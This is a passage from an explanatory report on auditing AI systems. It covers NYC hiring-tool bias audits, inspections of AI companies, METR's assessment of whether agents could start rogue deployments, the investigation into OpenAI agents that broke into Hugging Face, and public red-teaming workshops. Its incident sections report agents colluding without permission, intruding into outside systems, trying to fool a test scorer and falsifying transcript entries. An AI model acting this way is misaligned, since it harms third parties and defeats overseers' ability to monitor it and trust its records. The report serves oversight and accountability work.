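US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The retailer's software has a ratio of 0.73, although selecting six more women would have raised it to exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer could publish this result and keep using the software.

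### How uncertain the ratio is

The 700 applicants are only a sample of the people the software might assess, so the ratio has a margin of error. A standard method calculates it from the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error here is √(1/66 − 1/300 + 1/120 − 1/400), or about 0.13. The table shows the resulting 95% interval for the ratio, and the interval for a sample about a tenth as large.

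| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| 70 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 0.78 | 0.35 to 1.74 |

With 700 applicants, the confidence interval for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's lies below 1, so the software probably does select women at a lower rate. But the interval includes 0.8, so the auditor can't be confident that the true ratio breaks the four-fifths rule. The auditor would need about 6,300 applicants, with the same selection rates, to be confident of that.

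With 70 applicants, the auditor can conclude almost nothing about whether the software favors men or women. It might select women at a third of the men's rate or at a rate well above the men's. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's from 0.78 to 0.89.

DCWP's rule does not require auditors to report a margin of error, but it does require employers to publish the number of applicants in each group, so a reader can calculate one. In one of DCWP's worked examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.33. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.44.

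### Looking for the audits

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required documents in *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They looked on company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed but did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then verified what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

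The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The 5% rate can't be generalized to all the city's employers, because the sample leaned towards professional employers that hire Cornell graduates and could include companies that the researchers already knew had posted audits.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and the one that weighs the score equally with an interview would not need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

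Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided the law does not cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have hidden a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

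Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, so that the law covered anything that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking. An inspector could then establish whether a company needs an audit without investigating how its recruiters make decisions. This broader definition seems better than the present one, even though it would remove a reason for employers to rely less on software, because nobody can check whether employers have in fact reduced their reliance.

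### Why the published ratios look good

The 18 reports included duplicates, because employers that use the same vendor sometimes post the same audit. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8.

Employers have a strong reason to publish only good results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the law at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the person suing. In a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The risk of federal enforcement fell in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

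*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of audits, with less favourable results. The researchers gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring.

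The gap between 53% and nine in 386 is smaller than it sounds, because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios and counts towards the 53% if any one of them is low. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups. The low ratios appeared only when auditors separated applicants by race or by race and sex together, not when they compared all men with all women.

### Missing applicants and made-up data

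Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Auditors must report how many people they exclude for this reason, and 83% of the audits excluded some. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have an unknown sex, the lowest possible selection rate for women assumes that all *x* are women whom the tool rejected, and the highest assumes that all *x* are women whom it selected:

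selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

If 50 more people had applied to the retailer without stating their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 66/350 to 116/350, or 19% to 33%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.63 to 1.10.

In the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under these extreme assumptions. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

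Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the 50 people of unknown sex the software selected, which the retailer already knows. If it selected 15, the range would shrink to between 0.66 and 0.86. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to report this number, and legislators could adopt that requirement at almost no cost to employers.

The rule also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's numbers. DCWP added this exception after public comments, and it is a reasonable response to tiny samples. But in the reports Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. An auditor could instead publish every ratio with its margin of error, or combine several years of data.

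An employer with too little data of its own may use an audit based on other employers' records or on "test data". Without this exception, nobody could audit a new tool before its first use. Yet some auditors replaced the missing data with scores from a random-number generator, which provide no information about the tool. When an audit pools several employers' records, a reader often can't tell how many of the applicants, if any, applied to the employer using the audit.

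### The measure, the missing pass mark and the choice of auditor

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues want them to cover other characteristics, such as age, disability and pregnancy. DCWP's categories are practical because employers already use them in reports to the federal government. Asking every applicant about disability would be more intrusive, and many would probably decline to answer. Matched applications may suit such characteristics better, because the auditor invents the applicants and does not need real people's medical histories.

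For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official ratio, the women's share divided by the men's, is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio among those interviewed is 4/16, or 0.25. The audit should use the employer's actual cut-off, or several cut-offs if employers set different ones.

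Wright and colleagues point out that the ratio also lacks a comparison with human recruiters. An applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.73 may ask for a person to decide instead, without knowing that the person's ratio would be 0.6.

The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates. The city's other anti-discrimination laws still apply to a tool with a low ratio, but someone has to bring a case. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum, even though any figure would be "fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". The case against a minimum is strongest for small employers. If a tool gave every applicant a 30% chance of selection, and 40 men and 30 women applied, chance alone would push one sex's selection rate below four-fifths of the other's about half the time. With 400 men and 300 women, this would happen only about 6% of the time. A legislator could avoid most of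 these false alarms by counting a failure only when the whole margin of error lies below the minimum. Small employers would then almost never fail, so they would need to pool their data for the test to detect discrimination.

DCWP bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, and those who have a job or financial interest at the employer or vendor during the audit. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Gerchick and colleagues found both 2023 and 2024 versions of 13 reports, and almost all had the same auditor in both years. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though employers may not have posted the failures.

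A second auditor could easily check the arithmetic, but the first has considerable freedom in choosing the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and exclude particular periods as long as they disclose the exclusion.

People who sell services for complying with the law also see problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software they built to automate these audits, and list demographic coverage, the impact ratio and data reliability among the issues that need attention.

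Wright and colleagues nevertheless credit the law with making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody measured the decisions of the recruiters who took over.

### Checking the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes two checks.

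The Comptroller's auditors first repeated DCWP's review of the published audits of 32 companies. DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but differences of opinion cannot explain so large a gap. DCWP's procedures required it to use its enforcement workbook and consult the city's technology office, but it had done neither.

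The auditors also called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. DLA Piper does not give the number of calls, so 75% could mean three out of four. But DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, and according to Hoodline (2026), the Comptroller found that DCWP had received only two about hiring tools. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so a small number of complaints would be poor evidence of compliance even if every call reached DCWP.

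DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to fix the routing of complaints and, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can judge how much the recruiter relies on the score. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the review confidential. This is sensible advice for a client, but it may keep the most candid reviews from the public.

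New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight within the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement action.

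DCWP also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to another law firm's alert, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), Levine has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, and the department has gained money, staff and a Research and Analytics Division. These changes should make it easier for DCWP to check audits itself instead of waiting for complaints.

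Even with more staff, however, DCWP would not know which employers use these tools. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of the tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. If this requirement covered every scoring or ranking tool, an inspector who found an unregistered one in use would have clear evidence of a violation.

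## Examining a company's practices and investigating an incident

An inspector who watches a recruiter use a hiring tool is examining the employer's practices more than the software. The same tool might do little harm if recruiters read every application but a lot if they reject everyone below a certain score, and testing the tool would not show which they do.

Much of what people want to know about an AI company can't be learned by testing its models. Suppose the school chatbot's maker requires a trained person to read every self-harm alert within an hour, and its written policy lets the head of safety stop a release. Test scores don't show whether staff follow the rule or whether anyone has ever used that power. For frontier developers' internal use of AI, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying incidents inside the company, whether its internal agents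 could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up its research. An outsider with access only to the released model can't do much of this.

### Documents, interviews, records and controls

The auditor begins by requesting documents. It is better to ask first for complete lists of alerts, releases, incidents and exceptions to policy, and then choose examples from them, because a company asked for examples of alerts that staff handled will send good ones. An empty list is also informative, because if 60,000 pupils use a company's chatbot and the company has no recorded incidents, it probably isn't recording them.

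Sometimes a company finds a problem by gathering records for an outsider. In July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search seems to have missed the incident because of how transcripts were selected for reading, so an auditor should check that a list of records is complete before sampling from it.

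The auditor should then interview staff one at a time, without their managers present. The auditor might ask the product manager, the on-call engineer and the head of safety who could have stopped the last release. If they give three different names, probably nobody clearly has the authority. Asking about particular events ("What happened to the last alert you got at night?") works better than asking whether people follow the procedure, because almost everyone says they do.

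Even honest staff can be wrong about their own work, so interviews are most useful for finding out which records to look at. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report that May and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

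The auditor then traces a sample of alerts through those records, checking when each one arrived, who opened it, what they did, and whether the school heard about it. Suppose the auditor picks 40 of last term's 2,000 alerts at random and finds that staff handled all 40 on time. By the same arithmetic as for clean test attempts, staff could still have handled about 7% of all alerts late, or roughly 140. If one alert in twenty arrives between midnight and six, the sample will contain only about two of those, so it makes sense to draw an extra sample from the night shift.

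It also helps to work backwards from schools' complaints to the alerts that should have preceded them, because an auditor who starts from the alerts can't find those the system never raised. Releases are usually few enough for the auditor to trace all of them, and the dates alone can reveal problems. If the head of safety approved a launch on Tuesday and the test results arrived on Thursday, the approval can't have depended on the results.

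Finally, the auditor tests whether a control works in practice. For the alerts, this could mean sending a message about self-harm from a test account at two in the morning and timing the response. Someone senior has to know about the exercise, so that nobody sends the police to look for a child who doesn't exist, but it must be kept from the night shift. A veto over releases is harder to test, since no company will stage a false launch. The auditor can look for a past use of the veto and, if there isn't one, report that it has not yet been used.

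These steps take far longer than reading a company's own report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Tests of the released models might have shown the faster progress, but could not have separated the effect of AI from the effects of more staff or computing power.

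*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a much lighter review. The reviewers also worked for METR, but they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but the reviewers have to trust the company's facts. Both reviews appeared under METR's name within three weeks of each other, so readers need to check which kind they are reading.

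### The Carnegie Mellon framework

An auditor of an ordinary deployed system can start from a published procedure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe one that they developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They call the work "assurance" rather than "audit" because it covers how people built the system as well as what it does, can begin before the system is in use, and aims to improve the system rather than to punish anyone. The framework has four parts:

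- A responsibility matrix sets out how far each of six groups is responsible for each stage of the system's life. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The stages run from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use.
- An interview protocol lists questions for each group about each stage.
- A maturity matrix is a marking scheme with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
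- A report template covers the findings and recommendations.

The auditor first identifies the person in each role, which can reveal that nobody is responsible for something. The auditor then conducts interviews and collects data, code, models and documents. Under each heading, the auditor marks the process and the outcome separately. Under "organisational feasibility", for example, a team's process is lagging if nobody considered how people do the task today. The outcome is lagging if the old way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. Separate marks make sense because a careful team can still build a poor system, and a good system can be the result of luck. For each weak mark, the auditor takes the recommendation from the description of the next level up.

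The whole system then gets one of four grades, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Other auditors should adopt this grade, so that a company that withholds its records still gets a grade rather than no report. The headings all carry equal weight, which is a weakness because poor monitoring of a tool that allocates housing counts no more against the system than a poor business case for it.

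Members of the research team tried the framework on two real systems, with interviews of one to two hours.

| | Tool for tagging business documents | Tool for allocating housing assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Large private firm | Public agency |
| State of the system | Abandoned | In testing |
| People interviewed | 4, none of them end users | 7, including 3 end users |
| Examples of problems found | Leaders pushed for the project with little evidence that it was feasible; designers did not properly consult the intended users | An end user wanted to know what effect the model was having and had no way to find out |

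The designer of the tagging tool described it as "building something that no one was asking for". Users disliked it in testing, and the firm never deployed it. An accuracy test would not have revealed this problem, because software can accurately tag documents that nobody needs tagged. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation that can do only one assessment may get the most from it at the start, when it is still easy to change course. People also leave projects and forget details. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work from long before.

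The trials tested only half of the framework. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they could grade outcomes only on what people told them. A practicing auditor in that position should arguably have given the lowest grade on the researchers' own scale. The researchers also interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one end user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions.

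The researchers consulted six experts from financial services, car-making and a non-profit. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily, but the experts had only seen a ten-minute presentation and had not used the framework. Three thought errors could arise, for instance because different assessors would judge the same evidence differently. The trials could not test for such disagreement, because no second team assessed the same systems. One expert found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

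A lawyer at a car company could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for outside assurance, since internal teams know the business better. Two experts wanted the assessor to stay on as a partner to help the company improve. Companies might well prefer that, but the assessor would eventually be assessing the results of its own advice. Part of the research funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance.

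### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how an inspection can cover several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

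METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of a model can show whether it has the means, and the model's reasoning gives clues about motive. Opportunity depends on how well the company monitors its agents and secures its computers, so an evaluator who sees only the model can say little about it.

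METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The finding is now about nine months old, which in this field is too old to rely on as a description of current models. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, instead of tying it to public releases, with the next round tentatively planned for late 2026.

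METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the disclosure of its non-public details, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

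As a result, readers can learn something from the report about the four companies as a group, but very little about which of them has the weakest monitoring, which is probably what a customer or regulator would most like to know. METR acknowledges that it designed the exercise partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. The concessions may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt, but an auditor with a legal right of entry would not have to make them.

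### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They reported their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

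They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI let them use its models free for the analysis, which would have cost about $400,000. They had agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
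6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI added the last question. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. They stated that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked cut removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and some changes to structure, emphasis and tone.

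#### How the evidence grew

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They found the data too limited, and OpenAI twice invited them back. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel, though the investigators already had some of these. In total, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from that channel, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

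To check whether anything was missing, they also drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the channel, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. An auditor would trace a school's complaints back in the same way. Wijk and colleagues say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to publish conclusions based on a sample the company had picked.

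#### What the outsiders added

The outside investigators' findings are hard to separate from OpenAI's. OpenAI published its findings on the same day as the investigators (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and it acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

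The investigation changed public knowledge of the incident most by revealing its scale. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), but the investigators counted about 700. They also published evidence from the agents' raw reasoning about why the agents attacked. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators found that the test had contributed to the incident. Its designers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route. A developer can respond by removing impossible tasks from its tests, or at least by watching agents more closely when they attempt them.

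#### What they could not find out

The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but couldn't test whether changing one condition, such as the wording of the instructions, made the behaviour disappear.

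Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators noticed were small and obvious, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to notice.

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although it was the other model in the incident. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, contained mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was describing. They saw no sign that the model had lied, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

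Other gaps came from the agreement. The investigators did not cover unauthorised communication between agents during training, which had begun in May, or the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They were not asked whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The most important exclusions for anyone judging the company were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they worked for OpenAI.

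The report therefore investigates the agents rather than auditing OpenAI. It explains why hundreds of agents joined in, but not who at OpenAI should have noticed or why they didn't.

#### The critics and the investigators

Within days, commenters on the forum LessWrong complained that the team for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was far too small and the questions too narrow. One called it "laughably unacceptable" to have a model from the incident analyse the evidence if models really might be conspiring. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. This commenter praised the investigators but blamed OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board,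 which investigates American plane crashes, through legislation if necessary.

Others replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice, that it may have been protecting research secrets, and that the result was much better than a company's account alone. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. They thought it was valuable to bring in outsiders while the company was still working out what had happened, and argued that they could not have analysed so much data in the time they had without AI help.

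Cotra (2026) makes a broader case for this kind of work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outsiders should for now concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Rival developers could then learn from it, scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were. Apollo Research responded to the same vagueness by writing four precise claims for developers to defend. The two approaches complement each other reasonably well, because the evidence Cotra wants would help people write better claims.

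Cotra thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. That is a good answer to the fear that OpenAI shaped the conclusions. The report's content is another, since a company with full control would be unlikely to have chosen to publicise 700 agents. But openness about the evidence doesn't resolve the complaint about scope, because the investigators had no evidence on the questions OpenAI had excluded. The team also withheld the prompts it had given to its AI analysts, which another researcher would need to repeat the work.

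The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers worked against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review deep investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyse the training data.

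OpenAI gave the access voluntarily, and Platformer points out that nothing required it to make so much detail public. OpenAI also negotiated the terms more than two weeks after the attack began, when it already knew what might embarrass it. A developer could agree the terms with an investigator before anything goes wrong, including the right to follow the evidence beyond the initial questions. It should also promise to preserve the logs and keep a copy of the model that investigators can run under strict security. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators need to be able to experiment on it.

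## Running workshops with the public and affected people

Workshops let auditors learn from the people who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions, as well as from the company's records and staff. Auditors bring some of these people together for a few hours or a day, let them try the system, and record what they find. In a participatory audit, participants also set the standards for judging the system, a task otherwise left to specialists.

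### What participants add

People without technical training can point out harms that are missing from specialists' lists. At a workshop on the school chatbot, a pupil might mention that her family shares one tablet, so her father can read what she told the chatbot about him. Testers with their own laptops could easily miss this. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) report in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* that participants raised impacts that current lists of AI risks and harms leave out. They were discussing a tool that NHS Scotland uses to predict which patients will need hospital treatment in the next year, and a prototype that analyses young children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their carers.

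Participants also recognise harms that depend on local language and context. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) by IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, describes an exercise the agency ran in late 2024. One tester asked a model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, jailed for gambling, drunkenness and drug use respectively. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, which matched local stereotypes. A grader in California would probably have missed this. One reply proves little, since a model that assigned those three names at random would match the stereotypes one time in six, but the auditor can use it to decide what to test next.

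Participants can also judge which harms matter most. Before the Singapore exercise, groups from nine Asian countries each voted for the three kinds of prejudice that concerned them most. India's group put caste first, and five groups chose prejudice about people's home region. Neither is a category in BBQ, a common bias benchmark written for English speakers in the United States, so a model could get a perfect score on BBQ without being tested for these concerns. Most of these participants knew little about AI, but they were specialists in language, culture or society.

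Workshops can reveal problems in an AI system, but it is harder to show that a conventional audit would have missed them. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026), 21 people judged Wikipedia search results for "famous doctor". One ranking model got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance, yet participants noticed that its results were mostly about European men. But the facilitators had opened the session with a search for "chemist", chosen partly because its results had the same lack of diversity, which more or less told participants what to look for. Specialists have also been finding such patterns in search results for years.

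*Queering the Audits* (2026) reports on a 16-person workshop on AI harms to queer communities. It acknowledges that, without a comparison, it can't show that participants found harms a technical audit would miss. An auditor could make that comparison with little extra work. Before the workshop, specialists would write down the harms they expect and seal the list. Afterwards, the auditor would count how many of the workshop's findings are not on it.

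### Choosing, testing and interpreting

Workshop participants can choose what to test, do the testing, or interpret the results. Organisers should decide early which of these they want, because it affects how many people to invite. Twenty people in a seminar room can discuss what to test or what the results mean, but they are unlikely to come across a rare failure. Two thousand people at a convention are more likely to find one, though the group is too large for a discussion.

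Before the Singapore exercise, participants voted on what it should test. They met online on two days, shared examples of prejudice in English and their own languages, and set the priorities that the organisers then turned into five challenges. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a process that starts even earlier, with residents choosing which AI system to audit. Few projects give participants this much say. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University as saying that projects involving community members rarely let them help design the measurements.

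The most famous testing event took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. Mislove's White House article *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Anyone who tried every task had less than two and a half minutes for each on average, which favoured quick tricks over the slow conversations many people have with chatbots. The organisers had changed the format by the following year, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the second event "less flashy and more procedural", with less interest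 in one-off prompts.

In November 2024, 54 people at a workshop in Singapore spent half a day testing four models for cultural prejudice, in English and in their own languages. They did not know which model they were using, and the organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, without hackers' tricks. Questions that framed a prejudice positively were particularly effective at drawing out prejudiced answers. For example, when a tester asked which of three regions had the prettiest people and begged for a one-word answer, the model's reply was "Seoul". In December, 308 people took part in an online version.

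PHAWM (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies), a £3.5 million project led from the University of Glasgow, focuses mainly on interpretation. It used the two health tools as test cases. The university's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) reports that the 17 participants easily identified possible impacts but felt daunted when asked how to measure them. Step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures helped. Participants wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and asked for a third verdict besides pass and fail.

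The free auditing tool the project released in February 2026 still records a pass or a fail against each participant's criteria, according to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026). A third option would be worth adding, because a parent may think that a tool would help her child but also embarrass him in class, and a forced "fail" would leave out the benefit she sees.

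Rezk's search workshops, held in November and December 2025, are the project's most recent. At the end of each one, participants linked the qualities they valued in search results to the consequences they feared. The researchers sorted these consequences into 18 kinds of concern, from the effort of checking sources to political polarisation. People associate these consequences with search engines in general, and nobody measured whether the system in front of the participants caused any of them.

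### From recruitment to reporting back

Organisers should recruit people who are subject to the system's decisions as well as people who use it. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of recruitment for participatory AI projects, counted 24 papers that involved users of a system's decisions and 14 that involved the people those decisions were about. For the school chatbot, pupils who tried it once and gave up probably have more to tell organisers than teachers do, though teachers are easy to find and these pupils are harder to reach.

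Pay should cover people's time and not depend on what they find. Rezk and colleagues paid £40 for two and a half hours, or £16 an hour. They chose 21 of 32 applicants for a mix of ages, backgrounds and reasons for coming, but most were under 35 because the team had advertised around one university.

Participants need very little teaching. In Glasgow, the introduction took 20 minutes, during which the group checked whether TikTok explains its recommendations as clearly as European law requires. IMDA showed its testers a "wrong" and a "right" prompt side by side. It is best to collect people's own concerns before showing them examples, to avoid the problem with the "chemist" search.

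Tasks and prizes affect what participants find. In Singapore, participants earned three points for a successful example that took one prompt, two for two prompts and one for three, because the organisers wanted short examples for a benchmark. Single prompts produced 86.1% of the accepted examples. IMDA presents this as a sign of how easily bias appears, but participants had earned the most points for single prompts. The same scoring would not suit the school chatbot, because its testers need time for long conversations. The Singapore organisers also gave bonus points for covering at least four of the five kinds of prejudice, which is worth copying.

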